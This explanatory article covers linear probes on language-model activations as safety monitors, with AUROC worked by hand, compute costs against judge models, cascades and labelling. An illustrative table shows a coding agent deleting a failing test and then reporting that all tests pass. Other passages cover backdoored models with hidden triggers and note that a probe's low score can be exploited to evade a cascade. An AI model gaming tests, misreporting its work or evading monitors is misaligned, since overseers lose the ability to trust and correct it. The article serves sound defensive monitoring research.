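# Linear probes on hidden states as monitors of language models: cost, training data and the reliability of AUROC

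## What a linear probe reads and how its accuracy is measured

A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a single score from the numbers a neural network produces while working out its output. Researchers first used probes to study how networks represent their inputs. More recently, AI developers have used them to monitor language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The score then indicates whether the model is in a state its operator does not want, such as looping, deceiving a user or helping someone plan a cyberattack. Probes are attractive mostly because they add very little computation. They reuse numbers the model has already computed, whereas a second language model has to process the whole text again.

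### Hidden states and the probe equation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. A long answer takes thousands of these rounds.

To choose the next token, a language model represents each token in the text as a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the token's list using its current numbers and those of the tokens before it. Each updated list is called a hidden state, or activation. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces 80,000 hidden states. Only the last layer's hidden state for the last token is used directly to choose the next token. The others are intermediate results that people don't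 normally inspect.

A linear probe takes one of these lists and computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights (one for each entry of h) and b is a constant. The term w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the products. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Take a toy hidden state with three entries, (2, 1, −1), weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and b = −0.3. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, adding b gives 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, start from this same equation for a probe that detects harmful exchanges. In their version h can also be the hidden states of several layers joined end to end.

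To train a probe, the developer runs labelled examples through the language model, stores the hidden states, and searches for the w and b that make p high when the unwanted state is present and low when it is absent. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −log p for an example with the state and −log(1 − p) for one without it, so a confident mistake is penalised far more than a hesitant one. The language model's own parameters, about 70 billion in Llama-3.3-70B, stay frozen, and training a probe on one layer of that model adjusts only 8,193 numbers.

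Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network that measure it without affecting it. They also noted that fitting a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it can only divide hidden states with a flat boundary, and a network could hold the relevant information in a form that no flat boundary picks out. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same image file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains all the information in the picture, but a person who needs to spot the lion in time can only use the picture. Similarly, a layer can't add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, but it can make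 that information easier for a linear probe to use. Probes on deeper layers did better. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of validation images wrong, and a probe near the output got 31% wrong.

However, those probes predicted the same classes that ResNet-50 had learned to recognise. A language model learns to predict text and to give good answers, and neither goal requires it to represent "this answer is deceptive" in a form that a weighted sum can use. Researchers therefore need to test, for each unwanted state separately, whether the model represents it in such a form.

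### One step of generation with a probe attached

Suppose an operator attaches a probe to layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, the layer that *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) used to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. The model has written 40 tokens of its answer to a user's question.

To produce token 41, the model runs token 40 through its layers. After layer 31, a copy of the hidden state goes to the probe, which does 8,192 multiplications and adds up the products to get a score of, say, 0.62. Layers 32 to 80 run as they would without the probe, and the model picks token 41. Meanwhile, the monitoring software compares the score with the threshold above which it raises an alarm. The operator has set the threshold at 0.9, so 0.62 doesn't trigger an alarm. One token later, the score is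 0.93, and the alarm goes off.

After an alarm, the operator might block the answer, delay it briefly or send the conversation to a more expensive check. In practice, a single token's score is an unreliable basis for any of these, so most monitors combine the scores of many tokens into one. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, average scores over a sliding window during training, because one token with an extremely high score could otherwise cause a whole exchange to be flagged.

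It is safer to treat a probe's score as a position on a scale than as a probability. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated, meaning that the scores did not match the actual frequencies, so a score of 0.93 does not necessarily mean a 93% chance that something is wrong.

The more compute-intensive check is usually a judge model, a language model prompted or trained to judge from text whether the unwanted state is present. McKenzie and colleagues built both kinds. For the prompted judges, they computed a score from the likelihoods the judge assigned to two possible continuations, one describing the conversation as high-stakes and the other as low-stakes. For the trained judges, they replaced the last layer of a language model with a classifier and retrained the whole network on labelled conversations. A judge can also give its verdict in words, but then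 there is no score to set a threshold on.

### True alarms, false alarms and held-out data

Measuring a monitor's accuracy requires examples already labeled as positive (containing the unwanted state) or negative (not containing it). At a given threshold, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags.

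Suppose a probe gives three positives the scores 0.92, 0.71 and 0.40, and four negatives the scores 0.80, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags two of the three positives and one of the four negatives, so the TPR is 67% and the FPR is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 reduces the FPR to 0% but also reduces the TPR to 33%. With a threshold of 0.3, the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 50%.

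These rates mean little if the developer computes them on the examples used to fit or tune the probe. With 8,192 weights, a linear classifier can almost always separate a few dozen examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Alain and Bengio warned in 2016 that a probe with too many inputs can overfit, which would make its readings meaningless. The remedy is to compute the rates on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples that the developer uses neither to fit the probe nor to choose its settings.

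A developer who tries 80 layers and reports the best score on the test set has used the test set to choose a layer, and some of that layer's lead will be luck. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used three datasets with no prompts in common. They fitted probes on the first, chose thresholds on the second (the validation set) and reported errors on the third (the test set). They also drew the test data from different distributions than the validation data, so that a threshold could not look good just because the two sets were similar.

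When there are few examples, cross-validation makes better use of them than setting some aside for testing. The developer splits them into, say, five parts, fits a probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served once as the test set. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 by cross-validation. When a layer is chosen for its high cross-validation score, that score is a somewhat optimistic estimate of how the probe will do on new data.

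### AUROC by hand

TPR and FPR depend on the threshold, which makes two monitors awkward to compare. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting as half.

The seven scores above form 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one positive and one negative. A pair counts as 1 if the positive has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise.

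| | Negative 0.80 | Negative 0.40 | Negative 0.25 | Negative 0.10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Positive 0.71 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Positive 0.40 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |

The sums add up to 9½, and 9½ / 12 is about 0.79. A probe that ranked every positive above every negative would get 1, and random scores would average 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Ranking by w·h + b without the sigmoid would give the same value, because σ preserves their order. The ratio of positives to negatives doesn't matter either, so doubling the negatives by copying each one would leave the result at 0.79. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing probes across datasets, but a high value does not guarantee a usable alarm, because the area covers every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all harmless conversations. The probe that McKenzie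 and colleagues rated best had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. On the test data, with the threshold set so that 1% of negatives raised an alarm, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations.

### From research instrument to deployed monitor

Alain and Bengio used probes on image networks to see what each layer contributed and to diagnose models that trained badly. From about 2023, researchers began to train probes on language models to detect content and behaviour such as hazardous information, untruthful statements and deception. Anthropic built "defection probes" for models that it had deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal once a trigger appeared. It used a small set of generic training examples, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The probes still reached AUROCs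 above 99%, but a tendency that arises by accident may be harder to detect than one that researchers planted.

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their findings had informed the misuse probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. The design they selected passes hidden states through a small neural network and learns which tokens to weight most, so it is not a plain linear probe. The same month, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic described a system with a linear probe as its first stage. They ran it in shadow on live traffic, where it scored conversations without interfering in them, and it flagged 0.05% of them.

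In February Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, also at Anthropic, announced probes to detect cyber misuse alongside the release of Claude Opus 4.6. By June such a probe was screening all traffic to Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Suspicious conversations go to a judge model, and the decision to block is based on both the judge's output and the probe's.

OpenAI calls its probes "activation classifiers". The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes their use on two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. When the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or resume. OpenAI trains the classifiers afresh for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Any probe needs the same retraining, since weights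 fitted to one model are of no use on its successor. *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, presents the safeguards for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, as building on those for GPT-5.6.

Three large developers now use classifiers on activations, though the deployed versions are not all linear and most send what they flag to a second check. Anyone considering this has two questions to settle, and the first is how much computation the monitor needs. Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes detected jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, and reports a "significant compute cost".

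The accuracy that a developer reports can be unreliable when the test set is small. In the example with seven scores, lowering one positive's score from 0.40 to 0.05 would cut the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.58. Larger test sets give steadier results, but their labels can still be wrong or their examples unusually clear-cut. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their evaluation data and discarded the conversations it rated as ambiguous. Their manual checks largely agreed with the remaining labels, but a monitor on live traffic also has to score ambiguous conversations.

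## What a probe costs and detects compared with a judge model

A linear probe needs roughly a millionth of the computation of a medium-sized judge model. The saving matters less than that ratio suggests, because a judge usually costs only a fraction as much to run as the monitored model, and because building a probe takes work that the ratio doesn't include. Probes have mostly been about as accurate as small and medium judges and less accurate than the best ones. Some developers therefore use both, sending a conversation to the judge only when its probe score looks suspicious.

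### Operations per token

For each token, a probe on a hidden state of width d does d multiplications and about d additions, or about 2d operations in total. Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states have 8,192 entries, so a probe on one of them does about 16,384 operations per token.

A judge with N parameters does about 2N operations per token, since it uses almost every parameter once, in one multiplication and one addition. If a model switches on only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those. A judge with 8 billion parameters therefore does about 16 billion operations per token. This is about 977,000 times the probe's 16,384, in line with the factor of a million that McKenzie and colleagues report.

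How much a probe saves over a judge model depends on the design of both. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a probe that uses 46 layers of width 4,096. It does 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token, while a judge with 4 billion parameters does 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes, which contain small neural networks, are over 10,000 times cheaper than Gemini judges.

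The figure of 2N is somewhat low because it omits the computation a model uses to compare each token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. A judge also has to process its instructions, and some judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Repeated checks can require even more computation. Suppose a judge checks a 1,000-token answer after every 50 tokens and starts from the beginning each time. It processes 50 + 100 + … + 1,000 = 10,500 tokens instead of 1,000. A judge can avoid this by keeping its intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory, in a KV cache.

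An operator also pays to run the monitored model, so replacing a judge with a probe reduces the total bill by far less than a factor of a million. Llama-3.3-70B does about 140 billion operations per token. An 8-billion-parameter judge adds 11% to that, and a probe adds about 0.00001%, so replacing the judge with the probe would cut total computation by about a tenth. The saving is larger when the judge is larger. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the model by about 25%. A judge as large as the monitored model would roughly double the bill.

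### What "zero overhead" leaves out

McKenzie and colleagues assume that obtaining the hidden states adds no overhead. This is nearly true if the probe runs inside the program that runs the model, because the hidden state is already in the GPU's memory and only the probe's score, a single number, has to leave it.

Exporting the hidden states themselves means moving far more data than exporting the text. A model with 42 layers of width 2,560 that uses two bytes for each number produces 42 × 2,560 × 2 = 215,040 bytes of hidden states, or about 215 kB, for every token, while the token's text takes up about four bytes. One layer produces about 5 kB. If a server generates 5,000 tokens a second across all users, exporting every layer means moving more than 1 GB a second, and exporting one layer means moving 26 MB a second.

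Developers rarely need to save hidden states from live traffic, but they do need hidden states to train a probe. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving them to disk when a probe uses a single layer, because developers can then try new probe designs without running the language model again. For probes on all layers, the files get so large that it can be better to recompute the hidden states during training. Even with one layer, a prompt of a million tokens fills 16 GB at the width of Llama-3.3-70B. When the Gemini team added very long prompts to its training data, training became 22 times as expensive. Saved hidden states can also contain private information from users' prompts, so Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, advise treating them as sensitive data.

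Many operators run open-weight models with vLLM or SGLang, which normally return text, so somebody has to write code to run a probe inside them. A team at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group wrote such code for both programs and released monitors for 29 open-weight models (*SingProbe Technical Report*, 2026). The team had to adapt the monitor to each model separately, whereas a single judge could have screened the text of all 29. An operator can also keep the same judge after updating the monitored model.

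A prompted judge also needs no training examples, only a description of the unwanted state. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their probes on about 70,000 labelled prompts. Labels for probes often come from a judge. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their later probe on scores from a classifier that they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, so they still had to run a judge to produce the training data. If the operator later changes its definition of the unwanted state, it can rewrite a judge's prompt, whereas a probe needs new labels and retraining.

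Most of a probe's costs are fixed, while a judge's cost grows with every conversation. A company with millions of conversations a day will probably recover the cost of a probe quickly. Someone who runs one agent for a few hours a week may never recover it and may be better off with a judge.

### Measured delays

Operation counts predict delay poorly, because moving data and starting each step on a GPU also take time. Meyoyan and Del Corro measured the delay directly by running 2,000 prompts through Llama-3.2-3B, one at a time, and generating a single token for each. They compared three probes, which used the hidden states of all layers, with three separate guard models (judges trained for content moderation) that checked the prompt before Llama started.

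| Set-up | Time per prompt | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With a pooling probe | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With a scoring-attention probe | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With a self-attention probe | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| After ToxicChat-T5 (0.8 billion parameters) | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
| After WildGuard (7 billion) | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB |
| After Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

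The simplest probe takes an average or maximum of the hidden states and applies a linear classifier. It added 3.2 ms, or 12%, far more than one would expect from the amount of arithmetic involved. However, it runs only once per prompt, so the delay would be unnoticeable in an answer of several hundred tokens.

The comparison also puts the guard models at a disadvantage. Two of them are more than twice the size of the model they protect, while large developers usually use a guard smaller than the main model. Llama also waited for the guard to finish, whereas a small classifier can run alongside the main model without delaying the first token, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out. The extra memory is harder to avoid, since a second model needs room for its own weights.

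A probe has a clearer advantage while the model is writing its answer, because the probe's score for a token is ready in the same pass that produces the next token. A separate judge has to process the token after the model has picked it, so it is always at least one step behind. Ant Group's monitor, which passes the hidden states of three layers through a small attention block, added less than 0.5% to the cost of serving the model. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (Shu, Li and Xue, 2026) reports checks that take under a millisecond per token. A model that writes 50 tokens a second spends 20 ms on each, so a full millisecond would slow it by 5%.

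Running a judge during generation can hide much of its delay too. In *SentGuard* (2026), a separate judge checks each sentence while the model continues writing, and the system can stop an unsafe answer partway. Stopping early saved between 64 and 451 tokens on average, depending on the benchmark. A probe that stops the answer would also save tokens, so this is a reason to check during generation with either monitor. The judge still needs the same computation when its delay is hidden.

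*Run One, Get Two* (2026) describes ToRA, a compromise between a probe and a judge model. It adds a small set of trained weights to the model generating the answer and uses them to check each token. The check shares the model's main weights and KV cache, so it needs no second copy of either. It also uses spare computing capacity, because a GPU often spends more time during generation fetching weights from memory than doing arithmetic. Unlike a probe, which uses representations the model formed for another purpose, ToRA can adapt those representations to detect unsafe text.

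### Accuracy on prompts and finished text

Many comparisons of probes and judges test how well they classify users' inputs to a model. Inputs account for most of the tokens a service processes, so they are a sensible place to save money. But looping and deception happen in the model's output, so a good result on inputs is only indirect evidence that a probe would catch them.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attached probes to the largest of a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models and trained smaller models from the same family as separate classifiers. Running the classifiers took about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as running the largest model. The probes and classifiers were trained on the same prompts, half of which tried to obtain information about biological weapons. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 from people who had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards.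 The best linear probes did better than the 2% classifier but worse than the 9% one. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest classifier, so a probe's performance depends heavily on how it pools across tokens.

The team put a probe's own cost at 0.1%, but called the figure illustrative because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential. A direct calculation for a probe on one layer of a large model would give a figure thousands of times smaller. The team also retrained only the last layer of the large model as a classifier. It performed about as well as the 25% classifier at an illustrative cost of 4.25%, so it is an attractive option for a developer who finds a linear probe too weak.

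McKenzie and colleagues describe their probes on Llama-3.3-70B as comparable to judges with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probes had a higher average AUROC than prompted Llama-3.1-8B and both prompted and fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, but the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the larger prompted judges tended to do better than the probes. The researchers suspect that they hadn't found good training settings for the fine-tuned Gemma, so the fine-tuned Llama result deserves more weight. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best judge caught 55% of high-stakes conversations and the best probe caught 43%.

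In both studies, the probes used hidden states from a much larger model than most of the judges. Kramár and colleagues made a more equal comparison by training probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash and using the same model as one of their judges, prompted to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They scored every monitor by a weighted error, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. They also published results with missed attacks weighted 1.

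| Monitor | Weighted error, missed attacks count 5 | Weighted error, missed attacks count 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| The probe the team selected | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 3.71% | 1.78% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 1.63% |

In the main results, the language model Flash had a lower error than any of the probes. The best probe, which was trained on long prompts, had an error of 2.38%. The researchers write that another of their probes outperforms all the language models, but that probe had an error of 2.50%.

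With the lower weight for missed attacks, the selected probe beats every judge, partly because the team picked new thresholds for the probes to suit the new weights, while the judges' yes-or-no verdicts stayed the same. Operators should check that the weights resemble their own priorities. A single error figure can also make a useless monitor look acceptable. With the lower weight, the plain linear probe still ranked above Flash Lite, even though it missed every attack hidden in a long prompt and 93% of those spread over several turns.

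Meyoyan and Del Corro also found that the probes needing the least compute often don't match a judge model. They trained probes on one collection of prompts, tested them on another and reported F1 scores, which combine the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct (1 is perfect). The pooling probe scored 0.53, the self-attention probe 0.73 and the judge model WildGuard 0.71. In the timing test, the self-attention probe made Llama take half as long again.

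### Accuracy while the model is writing

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a linear probe that used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 to score an answer as the model wrote it, with the user's request as context. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, slightly more than a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and fewer than a classifier a third of Haiku's size. But it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions, which is a drawback for a service that many scientists use.

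Ant Group's monitor had an average F1 of 0.873 across eight benchmarks of unsafe answers, against 0.860 for the best separate guard model. The same design trained with an ordinary loss averaged only 0.854, so the lead came from the training method. The team also measured how well each monitor ranks individual tokens, which matters for stopping an answer at the right moment. On a benchmark the team built, its monitor had an AUROC of 0.960, against 0.890 for the best streaming guard. Both had 0.955 on FineHarm, a benchmark from other researchers, so the advantage on the team's own benchmark may come partly from how the team built it.

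Two smaller reports had similar results. *AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor for conversations that turn harmful without openly harmful wording. The monitor had a higher AUROC on both of the paper's balanced test sets than Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a guard model that checks text as it appears. Shu and colleagues found that a probe on one middle layer reproduced most of a strong guard model's decisions. They describe the probe as a substitute that favours speed over accuracy. Agreement with a guard model is weaker evidence than agreement with correct labels, since a probe can copy the guard's mistakes.

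### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap monitor scores every conversation and a judge checks only some of them. The average cost per conversation is

cost = C1 + f · C2

where C1 is the cost of the cheap monitor, C2 is the cost of the judge and f is the fraction of conversations that the judge has to check. With a probe, C1 is close to zero, so f decides nearly everything. A more elaborate probe that costs ten times as much can still save money if it sends fewer harmless conversations to the judge.

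Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A judge that checks all of them catches 90 of the harmful ones (90%) and raises about 500 false alarms (0.5% of the harmless ones). If the operator puts a probe in front of the judge and sets its threshold low enough to flag 98% of harmful and 5% of harmless conversations, the judge receives 98 harmful and 4,995 harmless conversations. The fraction sent to the judge, f, is then about 5.1%, and the cascade costs about a twentieth as much as the judge alone.

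If the two monitors' errors are unrelated, the judge catches 90% of the 98 harmful conversations, or 88, and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the 4,995 harmless ones, or 25. That is two fewer detections and 475 fewer false alarms than if the judge read every conversation. If both monitors wrongly flag the same harmless conversations, all 500 false alarms remain. Real systems fall between these cases, since both monitors are likely to flag a student's question about toxicology.

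There is some evidence that probes and judges make different enough mistakes to be worth combining. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores had with each other. A weighted average of the probe's score and Haiku 4.5's score stopped more attacks than either did alone. The team chose the best weights on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

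The same researchers built two cascades whose costs fit the formula closely. The first stage of the earlier one was a language model that cost a third as much as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. The formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second stage on all traffic. The later cascade, which monitored Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead used a linear probe as its first stage and passed 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43, and the team reports a roughly eightfold reduction.

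The newer, cheaper system seems no less robust than the earlier cascade. People who tried to break it found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the cascade. These counts are too small to show an improvement. If both systems were equally robust, the newer one would do at least this well by chance about half the time.

Anthropic's cascade sends every input that scores above a single threshold to the judge. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds and send only the inputs that score between them to the judge. They accept the probe's verdict of "harmless" below the lower threshold and "attack" above the upper one. The judge therefore doesn't have to check obvious attacks, but the probe alone can block a user.

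McKenzie and colleagues also sent the conversations closest to the median probe score, which they treated as the uncertain ones, to a judge model and averaged the probe's and judge's scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, checking 40% of conversations gave the same accuracy as checking all of them. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. In live traffic, perhaps one conversation in a thousand is a problem, so the median conversation is plainly harmless and an operator would have to look for uncertain cases at much higher probe scores.

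The Gemini cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues say that it deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash and cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. If all prompts cost the same, deferring 8% would cost about a twelfth as much. The deferred prompts may have been much shorter than average, since some test prompts ran to nearly a million tokens. However, an appendix gives the deferred share as about 3% for the same setting. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the cost saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

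If an attacker finds a way to keep the probe's score low, a cascade never sends the conversation to the judge, however good the judge is. A fixed test set will not reveal this weakness. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned about it, and the attacks they used for testing came from people who did not know about the probes.

### Monitoring without access to hidden states

People who rent a model through an API receive its text but not its hidden states, so they can't use probes. They can still use a judge model, and for agents there is a cheaper alternative. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, often by calling tools such as a search engine. Each step leaves a record, and *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) presents a monitor that uses only these records, known as telemetry.

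The monitor turns each step into a list of at least 43 numbers. They describe the text of the step, how uncertain the model was about its tokens, which tool it called, how long the step took and whether an error occurred. A small network then predicts the numbers for the next step. Dubey trained the network only on successful runs, so it needs no labelled failures. When a run starts to go wrong, the predictions get worse, and the monitor adds up the prediction errors until they cross a threshold. Collecting and scoring the numbers takes less than a millisecond per step.

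*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* describes a monitor that detected 71% of failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, with an AUROC of 0.872. It caught between 48% and 100% of loops, depending on the dataset. However, Dubey had deliberately caused most of the failures. On a small set of failures that occurred naturally, the monitor ranked runs no better than chance.

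The monitor also has to be calibrated to each model's healthy runs. When calibrated on Qwen 2.5 7B and tested on Llama 3.1 8B, it had an AUROC of 0.527 and raised a false alarm on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on Llama raised the AUROC to 0.885. On another research group's collection of agent runs, the AUROC was a decent 0.745, but at the 5% setting the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures. Most of those runs ended within three steps of the first mistake, which left little time for errors to add up.

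Dubey also tested a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 55% of failures (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%) and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases. Dubey had planned the cascade assuming a 90% catch rate and 2% false alarms. The judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which a tool had returned corrupted content. The telemetry monitor caught all the corrupted cases on the same data, so the two could work well together.

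Dubey accepts that hidden states beat telemetry for anyone who has the model's weights, but for some failures an exact check beats a statistical monitor. Dubey wrote a program that uses the tool results an agent received to recalculate the total it reports. The program caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the telemetry monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17%.

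## Collecting labelled examples of the unwanted state

The first step is to decide exactly what counts as a positive example, because a probe learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones. If the labels describe something slightly different from the state the operator cares about, the probe will detect that instead, and a test set labelled the same way won't reveal the problem.

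### Input, text so far or next action

Suppose an operator wants to catch a coding agent that cheats. The agent receives a buggy program and a file of tests, and it can edit both. The operator could ask about the input, the text the agent has already produced, or what the agent will do next.

| Step | What the agent does | Does the task make cheating possible? | Has the agent tampered with a test? | Will it tamper in the next step? |
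|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the program and the tests | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Rewrites a function, but one test still fails | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Deletes the failing test | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Reports that all tests pass | Yes | Yes | No |

The same run can contain four, two or one positive examples, depending on what the probe is meant to detect. A probe that classifies the input also flags honest agents, but it can pick out runs that deserve closer monitoring. The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues are an example. A probe that classifies the text so far flags cheating only after it has happened. A probe that predicts the next action could allow the agent to be stopped before it cheats, but its labels are noisier, because a model picks tokens partly at random and might cheat in one run and not in another from the same starting point.

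The boundary between positive and negative steps also needs a rule. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a hidden side task and used a judge model to find the first step that worked towards it. The paper labelled that step and all later ones positive, and earlier ones negative. Under this rule, a probe that detects the agent's plan one step before the agent acts on it is scored as a false positive.

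Another choice is whether to count failed attempts. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled coding runs in two ways. One label marked every attempted shortcut, such as tampering with a test. The other marked only shortcuts that worked, where the code passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. The team trained linear probes on each label, using 294 positive runs from the same problems in both cases. Probes trained on attempts ranked attempts above honest runs with an AUROC of 0.94. Probes trained on successes scored 0.44, which is worse than chance, because their training data included failed attempts as negatives. The gap was much smaller when the agent could not edit the tests.

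Deception is harder to define, since the label depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. In one honesty benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which the benchmark would count as a lie. But it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, so it may have been writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

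Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. Their training examples mostly contradict something established earlier in the transcript, such as the result of a tool call. The labels can therefore be determined from the transcript, and other developers can reuse the data for other models. The drawback is that this definition excludes statements that are true but misleading.

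### Where labels come from and what they cost

Human annotation is the slowest source. If reading an agent's run takes five minutes, 1,000 runs take 83 hours. People also disagree. When McKenzie and colleagues hand-checked samples from their six evaluation datasets, two annotators agreed on 78% of conversations. They agreed on only 58% for a collection of harmful prompts where cultural background often mattered. More annotators would not have helped much there, because the definition of "high-stakes" was too vague.

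A judge model is far faster. GPT-4o labelled each of those datasets in a few minutes, and computing for the whole project cost about $7,000, including failed experiments. However, a judge can only assess the evidence it is given. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a test in which a language model looked for cheating in 40 agent runs, given only the task, the transcript and the result. It was right 36% of the time and missed 65% of the cheating. Jiang and colleagues gave their judge much more evidence, including the original and final tests, a comparison of the two, and the hidden-test results. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with it on 95.9% of about 107,000 runs. The two projects used different tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is a good reason to give the judge evidence that the monitor won't have.

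Synthetic examples cost little more than judge labels. GPT-4o wrote the 8,000 training examples for the high-stakes probes in about three hours. But synthetic examples tend to be too easy to classify. The probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out synthetic data and about 0.92 on the evaluation datasets, most of which consisted of human-written text.

Contrasting instructions take even less work. The developer tells the model to be honest in one copy of a prompt and deceptive in the other, then uses the instruction as the label. The model may not obey, so someone has to check its answers. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a project that sampled truthful and deceptive answers from the model itself and kept those a judge confirmed. About 90% of prompts yielded a usable pair. Using answers written in advance by people or other models avoids this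 work, but a model's hidden states may differ between reading someone else's lie and producing its own.

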